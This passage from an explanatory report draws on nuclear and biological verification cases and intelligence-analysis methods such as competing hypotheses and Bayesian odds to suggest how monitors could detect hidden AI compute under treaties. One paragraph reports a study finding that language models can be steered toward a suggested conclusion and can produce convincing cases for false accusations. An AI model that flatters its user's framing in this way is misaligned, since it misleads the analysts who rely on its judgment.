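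The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program for much longer. In 1972 it signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. It soon set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, to develop them. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

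Tainted meat would have sickened people wherever they bought it, whereas an airborne leak would have sickened people downwind of the laboratory. When Matthew Meselson and other scientists mapped the victims' locations in the early 1990s, most lay in a narrow band that matched the wind direction on a single day. Outsiders could not do this test in 1979 because Soviet security officers had taken the hospital records. Outsiders learned the scale of the program, which employed tens of thousands of people, mainly from insiders, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989.

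### How samples contradicted North Korea

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloths and sent the dust for analysis.

Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that slowly turns into another element, americium-241. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place:

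americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after plutonium is separated and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given about the same date. The samples instead indicated at least three separations, between 1989 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium also didn't match the mix in the waste that supposedly came from the same batch.

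The samples disproved North Korea's declaration but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea refused the special inspection that might have settled this. The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea put off resolving the question, according to *IAEA's Activities in North Korea*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

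That agreement, the Agreed Framework, banned new reactors of the type North Korea had used to make plutonium. American analysts soon worried about a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite images had shown tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, the military crew at the site had also built North Korea's main nuclear complex, and workers had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor.

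All of this fit a secret reactor, but it also fit many other large underground projects. The American government treated the site as suspect. A South Korean opposition lawmaker, Kim Deog-ryong, went much further in October 1998. According to *Kumchangni*, a profile of the site by the Federation of American Scientists, he said the site was presumed to include reactors and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, and that North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

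North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea dropped the demand, and that the United States agreed to help it grow potatoes and kept sending food aid, which Washington described as purely humanitarian. In May 1999, 14 American specialists spent three days at the site. According to the official report, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they chose their own route, measured every underground area and saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

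The lack of equipment proved little about North Korea's plans. A State Department spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage when equipment would be expected, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The measurements were more useful because they showed that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing, though FAS notes that North Korea could have converted them with substantial changes. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

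For a suspected data center, the power supply and cooling correspond to the tunnel's dimensions. An empty hall should worry inspectors more if it has 100 megawatts of cooling than if it has none.

### Aluminum tubes, a defector and forged papers

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had biological and chemical weapons. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators found no active nuclear, biological or chemical weapons program. The only chemical weapons they recovered dated from before 1991.

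The nuclear judgment rested mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq was also trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, about ten times as many as it would have needed to make one bomb a year.

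The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts had concentrated on whether Iraq's aluminum tubes could work in centrifuges. Even the Department of Energy agreed that they could, but the useful question was whether they were better suited to centrifuges or rockets. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, so no answer Iraq gave could have counted in its favor. The rocket explanation had weaknesses too. Iraq kept trying to buy precise tubes abroad while accepting cruder ones from its own factories. Postwar investigators attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

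The judgment about biological weapons depended on the defector Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, he supplied almost 100 reports about mobile germ laboratories through a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him. The agencies attributed the claim to several sources, but the other three had supplied only one report each, and American officials had already identified one of those three sources as a fabricator.

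Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trucks took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Curveball also claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records later showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

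The forged papers, which described a sale of 500 tons of uranium from Niger to Iraq, are the best-known part of the story but affected the official judgment least. Of the agencies that thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, only the Department of Energy had given the uranium claim much weight. Among other errors, one paper referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received the papers in October 2002, and State Department analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The IAEA recognized the forgeries as soon as it received copies.

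To assess whether Iraq had chemical weapons, analysts relied on satellite images of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move such weapons. They saw more of these trucks from March 2002, but the United States had begun photographing many more sites that month. If a truck is present one day in ten, 10 photographs will show it about once and 40 about four times, even if nothing on the ground has changed. Anyone who tracks building work or truck traffic at data centers should therefore divide the number of sightings by the number of images.

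### Natanz, Libya and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz that the group said was for making reactor fuel. Independent analysts in Washington then studied satellite images and concluded that the site was probably an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors confirmed this in February 2003, when they saw more than 100 centrifuges and underground halls with room for tens of thousands.

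The inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that Iran had already made material for a bomb. Iran said the traces had come on secondhand parts from abroad. The IAEA compared them with samples from Pakistan, where the parts came from, and concluded in 2005 that the results largely supported Iran's explanation. Although the accusation about the plant was right, it would probably have been wrong to accuse Iran of making bomb material based on those traces alone.

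In October 2003, intelligence from American and British agencies led to the seizure of thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The agencies had penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so they knew which ship to divert. Libya had already begun secret talks about its weapons programs, and in December it agreed to give them up. Even with this intelligence, the search missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship, and that container reached Libya in March 2004. The IAEA learned of it because Libya reported it.

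The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced in September 2009 that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Their governments had watched the site for several years. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days before the announcement, apparently because it had learned that those governments knew. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. Iran said it wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. That explained why the plant was inside a mountain and perhaps why it was small, but not why Iran had hidden it from inspectors.

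### Why analysts were sure of Syria's reactor and unsure of a bomb program

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building at al Kibar in the Syrian desert. Seven months later, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials explained what they had told the president about the building and how good their evidence was.

| Judgment | Main evidence | Confidence |
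|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | Dozens of photographs taken on the ground, which matched satellite images | High |
| Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters for a decade | Repeated visits by senior staff from North Korea's nuclear complex | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | The design, a cargo shipment in 2006 and North Koreans in the area | Medium, then higher after the strike |
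| The reactor was for a weapons program | The lack of any other plausible use | Low |

Satellite images alone had not been enough to identify the Syrian building as a reactor. Analysts found it only after other intelligence pointed to the region in 2005, and by then Syria had covered it with thin walls and a false roof. No cooling system or large power supply was visible. In spring 2007 the United States acquired photographs of the interior, which showed a steel-lined reactor vessel and tubes for control rods. To check that the photographs came from the same building, analysts matched its windows, doors and ducts with those in the satellite images.

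The officials also tested other explanations. The building had no power lines to carry electricity away, and the site had no fuel tanks for an oil-fired power station or pipes for irrigation. They considered whether the reactor was for North Korea's use and decided it was probably for Syria's. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that they were less specific about why the reactor was unsuitable for research.

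Besides a reactor, a weapons program needs fuel, a way to separate plutonium and a bomb design. The officials knew of no reprocessing plant in the area and had not detected the other parts of a weapons program. They still believed the reactor was for weapons because they saw no other reason to take on the expense and risk of building it. They had "low confidence" in this conclusion because they had inferred it with little direct evidence, not because they thought it was unlikely.

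After the strike, Syria demolished what remained, often at night or under tarpaulins, and buried the site. The White House (2008) said this had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. One of the intelligence officials said more cautiously that the confidence level for weapons had not changed, although Syria's behavior certainly did not weaken the case. His caution was reasonable, since a state might also hide an undeclared reactor simply because it was illegal. The demolition was better evidence of what the building was, because it exposed concrete structures where a reactor's vessel and heat exchangers would be.

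Showing that a state broke an agreement does not always require proving that it sought weapons. According to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop (2008), Syria had already violated its agreement with the IAEA by building the reactor in secret. Similarly, a state that hides chips it has promised to declare is in breach even if nobody can show what it meant to do with them.

### What the correct judgments had in common

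The evidence about Syria was strong partly because its parts could not all fail for the same reason. A forger might have faked the photographs, but not the satellite images that matched them or the travels of North Korean officials. The agencies also had several kinds of evidence about Iraq in 2002, but their assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons influenced how they read all of it. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons had come from the confidence about biological ones. Curveball's inventions about biological weapons had therefore also strengthened the judgment about chemical weapons, which he had not reported on.

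Physical access settled the questions about Kumchang-ri and Natanz, but it gave false reassurance in Iraq before 1991 because inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared. Access also helps only if analysts are willing to change their minds. A CIA memorandum on the mobile laboratories said that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that they were well hidden. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the laboratories exist, and that a search would find them 60 percent of the time if they did. After a failed search, the chance should fall to about 62 percent:

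(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.62

If the searches were independent, a second failure would lower it to 39 percent. An analyst who becomes more confident after each failed search has made a mistake.

The correct judgments also usually came from people who had compared at least two explanations in detail, which is the purpose of the method called analysis of competing hypotheses. But an agency can do this well for one piece of evidence and still reach the wrong overall conclusion. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. One of its analysts later admitted that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war.

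### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These cases could make detection look easier than it is, because the table leaves out any program that nobody discovered. If ten states had secret programs and outsiders found six, a list of known programs would show six successes and no failures. Some programs are known only because the state confessed. In 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Foreign governments had suspected a program, but no inspector had found a bomb.

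Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had "zero known major failures". Undetected failures would not appear in that record, and those systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. If a system has caught three out of three attempts, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent, because a system with that rate would catch all three about 5 percent of the time. Weaker, earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared sites.

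Known false accusations are a biased sample too. The accusations against Iraq proved false because the United States invaded and searched the country, and the one about Kumchang-ri because North Korea let inspectors in. An accusation against a powerful state that refuses inspections may stay unresolved for decades. Agencies also don't usually publicize the suspicions they investigated and correctly dropped, so the public record makes their judgment look worse than it is.

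### A model of hiding and detecting

The past record is also a poor guide if technology changes the odds. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modeled a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others detect them, such as better satellites. They gave detection a score of 50 today and hiding a score of 20. The chance of detecting a program depends on the gap:

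chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)), where gap = hiding score − detection score

The chance of discovery is 98 percent at a gap of −10, where detection is ahead. It is 55 percent when the scores are equal and 12 percent at +10, so a fairly small shift can turn a good system into a poor one. The first term, 0.1, is the chance of discovery that remains however good the hiding is.

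Allison and Herzog assumed that technology for hiding improves smoothly, because companies develop much of it for other purposes, while detection improves in occasional jumps, often after a crisis. The table gives their estimates of the chance that at least one secret attempt goes undetected over ten years. For the last two columns, they assumed that more states try once hiding becomes much easier.

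| Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large, early upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

With the slowest growth and ordinary upgrades, hiding overtakes detection after about six years, and nearly all the risk comes after that. Early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk in that scenario but barely changes it in the fastest one, unless the number of attempts also rises. Allison and Herzog therefore suggest that if hiding improves very quickly, governments should focus on controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

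Allison and Herzog call the model a way to structure thinking, and its percentages are not forecasts. The scores have no units. At today's assumed gap, the formula puts the chance of detection above 99.9 percent, which is hard to believe given the cases of Iraq and the Soviet Union. Selection bias also affects the assumed rate of 0.05 secret attempts a year. Allison and Herzog checked that rate against four discovered programs. Two of them began after 1991, which works out to about 0.06 a year over 34 years. That count leaves out Libya and cannot include programs that nobody found. Doubling the assumed rate would raise the 16 percent in the table to 29 percent.

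### Where chips resemble nuclear material and where they don't

Nuclear monitors concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because they are hard to make, while a small laboratory can assemble a bomb almost undetected. Proposals for AI agreements focus on chips for a similar reason. Baker sees other similarities, such as the need to inspect companies without exposing their secrets. He expects that, with substantial preparation, verification for large-scale AI training could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. His argument depends on secure verification features in the chips, which most existing chips lack.

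The comparison with nuclear programs is weakest after a state has hidden or moved the evidence. Plutonium and uranium leave radioactive particles that are very hard to clean up. In June 2008, nine months after the strike on al Kibar, IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at the site, even though Syria had demolished and buried the building. An empty data hall, by contrast, may hold no trace of which chips it once contained. The nearest equivalent so far is the fingerprint that chips leave in a model's weights, but a state can avoid that test by keeping its models secret.

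A second difficulty is that almost any country can explain a purchase of 10,000 AI chips, because hospitals, banks and software companies all use them. By contrast, a country with no reactors has little innocent reason to separate plutonium, and Iraq could not explain its imports of growth medium. Chips in excess of civilian needs would be good evidence only if the monitor could reliably estimate those needs, which change every few months.

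A state that buys finished chips also skips the stage at which nuclear programs are easiest to detect. The reactor at Al Kibar took about six years to build, which gave foreign agencies time to find it. Chips are also much easier to move than a reactor or an enrichment plant. By weight, servers with 10,000 H100s would make up roughly a dozen truckloads, so a state could remove them in the days between a request for access and the inspectors' arrival. Stored plutonium is even easier to move and needs no electricity. Chips are useful only with power and cooling, so a state that moves them to escape an inspection must have a second site ready to run them or leave them idle.

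## Weighing rival explanations

Much of the evidence about a suspected secret stock of chips will fit an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. A monitor needs diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. American and British intelligence agencies teach analysts to look for it with a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Its questions are good ones to ask, but experiments have not shown that the method makes people's conclusions more accurate.

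### Heuer's eight steps

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He thought analysts usually pick an answer by intuition, look for evidence that fits it and stop there, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps to counter it.

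Suppose satellite images show a hall in State X with cooling for 60 megawatts. The local business register lists the hall as a cryptocurrency mine. A monitor would work through the steps like this:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. Here they are a secret state AI site, a cryptocurrency mine, and a private company's AI site that the state does not control.
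2. List the evidence, including the monitor's own assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. Drop the items that fit every explanation equally well. Reword, add or merge explanations if necessary.
5. Go down each column and try to reject explanations. The one with the fewest contradictions is probably the most likely.
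6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would change if they were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would change the result.

| Evidence | State AI site | Cryptocurrency mine | Private AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling for 60 megawatts | + | + | + |
| Power use stays level when electricity prices jump | + | − | + |
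| Several large fiber-optic cables | + | − | + |
| Police guard the access road | + | − | − |
| The owner pledged the servers for a commercial loan | − − | + | + |
| Contradictions | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Mines often shut down when electricity is expensive, and they need little network capacity. A secret state project would have little reason to borrow from a bank that publishes details of its servers. The cooling has no diagnostic value because all three kinds of site would need it, so the monitor drops it at step 4. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is.

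The private-site explanation ranks first only because of the loan filing. If the filing described servers at another address, nothing in the table would contradict the state-site explanation, which would then rank first. The monitor should therefore check the filing first. For step 8, the monitor might watch for a delivery of mining machines or for a ministry paying the electricity bill.

### What happened when researchers tested the method

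The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that ACH had shown a significant advantage over less formal approaches in an early experiment by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant. However, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, described Folker's results as mixed, because ACH had helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

Cheikes and colleagues ran their own test with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. Participants were asked to explain a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among three explanations. Half the participants took a tutorial in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and filled in a matrix as they read.

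The researchers measured bias as the correlation between how much people already favored an explanation and how strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it. Among participants without intelligence experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a large reduction in bias. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

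The large reduction comes from comparing seven people with five, so it is weak evidence. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) is a later journal report of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one test.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) measured accuracy using a puzzle with a known answer. Fifty British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just completed a half-day of ACH training, had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. The correct choice was the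 tribe with 30 percent of the population, which had a 46 percent probability given all the facts.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
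| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |

(The 100 percent in the fifth row covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could follow.)

Both groups did only a little better than random guessing, which would pick the correct tribe 25 percent of the time. ACH made analysts better at recognizing which facts were useful, but those who recognized them best were hardly any more accurate than the others in their group. The trained analysts were also much less likely to use the population shares, a step that is not part of ACH.

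Martha Whitesmith's *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) used a more realistic problem, a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraq's nuclear and biological weapons. The version of ACH taught to British analysts had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias, or on how many were swayed by the order in which they received information. According to a researcher's notes on Hypothes.is (2024), seven participants worked in British intelligence and 39 were from King's College London. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

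*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports a test with 191 people from Dutch and Belgian law faculties. Participants favored evidence of innocence whether or not they used ACH, so there was no bias toward guilt for the method to correct. They also seem to have applied the method badly.

A review of six experiments, quoted in the notes on Hypothes.is, concluded that none had demonstrated an overall benefit for intelligence analysis. One of the review's two authors had helped run three of the experiments, so it is not a fully independent check. But Whitesmith and the law researchers did not find a benefit either.

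### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the tribe puzzle left out the most valuable part of the method, which is listing the possible explanations. The puzzle gave analysts all four, but in a real case the correct one may be missing from the list. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and step 1 addresses this. The puzzle also ruled out deception, because the captured man had taken a truth serum.

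Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. This argument is persuasive for scoring and adding up evidence, which the puzzle tested well, but less so for thinking of explanations or suspecting deception, which it did not test.

Defenders could also say that most participants never really used ACH. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its rule of ranking explanations solely by the evidence against them. The other 20 were probably right to ignore the rule, since it discards useful information, but their results cannot show how well the complete method works. The low number who followed the rule does suggest that half a day of training is not enough to make people apply the method as written.

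Experienced analysts may gain little from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) because they already know about confirmation bias. The annotator on Hypothes.is suggests Heuer's ideas may have spread so widely that control groups benefit from them too. That would explain why ACH helped only the inexperienced participants in the Iowa experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Heuer wrote in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the procedure increases the odds of a correct answer, though he did not promise one. The experiments do not support his claim. His other argument, that a matrix leaves a record and helps colleagues see exactly where they disagree, is more plausible. The US National Academies also list better teamwork and documentation among the aims of such methods, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence on whether the methods achieve them. In the one group study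 they describe, all nine teams used ACH and still showed confirmation bias, but no teams worked without ACH for comparison.

### ACH with help from AI

AI models can fill in a matrix in seconds, and several projects from 2026 are relevant to whether a monitor should let them. *GroundWork* (2026) describes software that lets an analyst write two competing judgments and check both against a collection of documents. Its developers tried it on example scenarios and asked experts for feedback, which can show that the tool is useful but not that its users reach more accurate conclusions. *Before the Action* (2026) is a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, using ACH and other techniques. Models may be most helpful for generating hypotheses, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of the analyst's time.

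Letting a model do the scoring is riskier. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push toward a suggested conclusion. A monitor who asks a model to explain why a hall is a secret AI site may therefore get a convincing case for a false accusation. Asking again with the opposite suggestion would show whether the model's answer depends on the evidence or on how the question was worded.

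The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study that rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against American intelligence standards. Both tools scored relatively well on analyzing alternatives but struggled to describe source quality and express uncertainty. The study appeared by February, so newer models may do better. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, raises the concern that analysts who write with AI may drift toward the most common interpretation, which better models might not prevent.

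### Why counting contradictions can mislead

The table for the hall in State X has several faults that would remain even if the monitor followed every step perfectly. First, it treats all three explanations as equally likely at the start, ignoring the base rate, or how common each kind of site is. If nearly all such halls in State X are cryptocurrency mines, the monitor should need much stronger evidence to reject that explanation than to reject the others.

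Pluses and minuses are also a crude measure of strength. One analyst might give the loan filing two minuses against the state site, and another might give it one. Even if they agreed completely about the evidence, the first would rank the private site ahead and the second would call it a tie. Heuer knew that the count was only a rough ranking and told analysts to use their own judgment, but the method has no procedure for doing so.

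Ignoring the pluses also favors vague explanations, because they are hard to contradict. If the monitor added a fourth column for "some other lawful use", that column might have no minuses and rank first. Heuer wanted analysts to try to disprove theories, as scientists do. A single black swan disproves the theory that all swans are white, but the claim that State X has 50,000 hidden chips is about one particular case, and a single contrary fact will rarely disprove it.

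The count also treats every row as independent. If the monitor adds a newspaper article about the loan, the state site gets two more minuses, even though the reporter's only source was the same filing.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Heuer suggested a refinement that avoids much of this. Instead of a plus or minus, the analyst can write down how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Dividing two of these probabilities gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how diagnostic the evidence is:

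likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for deciding between the two. Bayes' rule then combines the evidence with the base rate:

new odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten similar accusations has proved true, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Power records show that a registered warehouse draws a steady 30 megawatts. The monitor thinks 40 percent of secret AI sites and 10 percent of falsely accused sites would show this pattern, which gives a ratio of 4. A foreign government then reports that the building contains AI chips. The monitor expects such a report for 30 percent of true accusations and 10 percent of false ones, which gives a ratio of 3. The new odds are 1 × 4 × 3 to 9, or 12 to 9, which is a probability of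 about 57 percent.

But if the foreign government based its report on the same power records, the second item adds nothing. Its ratio is 1, the odds are 4 to 9, and the probability is about 31 percent. Many cases fall in between, such as when the government used the power records but also spoke to a driver who delivered some crates. The monitor should then ask how much more likely the report is if the accusation is true than if it is false, given that both sides have already seen the power records. If that ratio is 1.5, the probability is 40 percent.

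The prior odds matter just as much.

| Chance before the evidence | After two independent items | If the second repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 80% |

Two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the accusation if they started with different estimates of how likely it was to be true. Since nobody has a good record of past accusations about secret AI compute, a monitor should try several starting estimates and report how much the result changes.

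With more than two explanations, the monitor multiplies the numbers down each column and then divides each product by the sum of the products. The table shows this calculation for the hall in State X, using invented figures and assuming that the four items are independent under each explanation.

| | State AI site | Cryptocurrency mine | Private AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of similar halls | 2% | 90% | 8% |
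| Chance of level power use | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of large fiber-optic cables | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of police on the road | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the loan filing | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| **Probability after all the evidence** | **12%** | **40%** | **48%** |

ACH ranked the mine last, with three contradictions. Here it is a close second, because mines are so common that an unusual one is still a plausible explanation. The numbers also make step 6 more informative. Without the loan filing, the state site would have a 45 percent probability, the private site 30 percent and the mine 25 percent.

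Bayes' rule is correct arithmetic, but its results are only as good as the numbers people supply. Teaching volunteers a step-by-step version did not improve their accuracy either, or help them deal with related evidence. A branching diagram that counts cases, much like the earlier table of 1,000 industrial sites, looks more promising. Intelligence analysts improved on simpler problems after they learned to draw one.

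### When expected evidence is missing

The absence of evidence has a likelihood ratio too:

ratio for a missing trace = (1 − chance of seeing it if the claim is true) ÷ (1 − chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a state is claimed to be running 100,000 H100s at one industrial site. At that scale, images might show a large substation 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 5 percent if it is false. If the images show no substation, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. A claim that started at 50 percent probability then falls to 5 percent.

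For a claim of 10,000 chips, the chance of seeing a large substation might be only 20 percent. Not seeing one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which lowers the claim's probability from 50 to 46 percent.

In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer thought that before writing "there is no evidence", people should ask whether they could realistically expect to see any. If India was hiding its preparations, the agencies' failure to see them was only weak evidence that no test was coming.

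### Treating deception as an explanation

Heuer recommended keeping deception as a possible explanation until there is evidence against it, or at least until a thorough search has found no sign of it. A well-planned deception should leave few signs, so a lack of them is not a good reason to rule it out early. But an analyst who explains every missing trace as concealment will never clear a state of the accusation.

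One solution is to list a well-hidden program and a poorly hidden one as separate explanations. Suppose a monitor gives each a 10 percent chance and no program an 80 percent chance. The monitor then runs a search that would find 90 percent of poorly hidden programs but only 10 percent of well-hidden ones, and the search finds nothing.

| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly hidden program | 10% | 1% |
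| Well-hidden program | 10% | 10% |
| No program | 80% | 89% |

The chance that a program exists has fallen from 20 to 11 percent, but if there is one, it is now very likely to be well hidden. American analysts confused these two conclusions when they took failed searches in Iraq as a sign of good concealment.

Deception can also make a state look guilty, and even a small chance of forgery can remove most of a document's value as evidence. Suppose a leaked memo describes secret chip purchases. It might have a 20 percent chance of reaching the monitor if the program exists, and a 0.2 percent chance of turning up through some misunderstanding if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a rival government would forge the memo if there were no program, the second probability rises to about 5.2 percent and the ratio drops to about 4.

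Heuer suggested noting beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could fake it and who would want to. Someone could forge a memo in an afternoon, but would need 60 megawatts of power to fake the heat from a 60-megawatt data hall. People seem to consider possible deception without much prompting. In Whitesmith's experiment, the possibility of deception or dishonesty affected judgments of credibility more than any other factor did.

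### Averaging several analysts' estimates

In the British experiment, simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished estimates improved them far more than ACH did. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent. For example, if an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which total 120, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. Then they averaged the adjusted estimates across analysts.

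| Estimates | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts with ACH | 26 |
| Analysts without ACH | 21 |
| All 50 analysts, after adjustment | 15 |
| Average of all 50 adjusted estimates | 9 |

The difference between the two groups of analysts could be due to chance, but the improvement from adjustment is too large to be. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts, so a small team could get most of it too.

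Part of this benefit does not depend on expertise, because averaging pulls extreme guesses toward the middle. It reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts much better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, while it did not improve the ranking produced by random numbers. The analysts must therefore have had some knowledge that was obscured by their individual mistakes.

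These figures come from a single puzzle in which everyone had the same accurate information. In a real case, averaging would not remove an error that all the analysts shared, such as trusting the same dishonest informant. Training can also help on real questions. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common biases improved forecasts of world events by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments.

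A monitor could use Heuer's first two steps to agree on the explanations and the evidence, then ask at least three analysts to estimate the probabilities separately before discussing them. It would adjust and average the estimates, and should also look at where they differ. If one analyst thinks 5 percent of secret state sites would have a commercial loan and another thinks 30 percent would, the monitor knows what to investigate next.

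## Stating likelihood and confidence

After weighing the evidence, an analyst has to report separately how probable the claim is (its likelihood) and how sound the basis for that probability is (the analyst's confidence).

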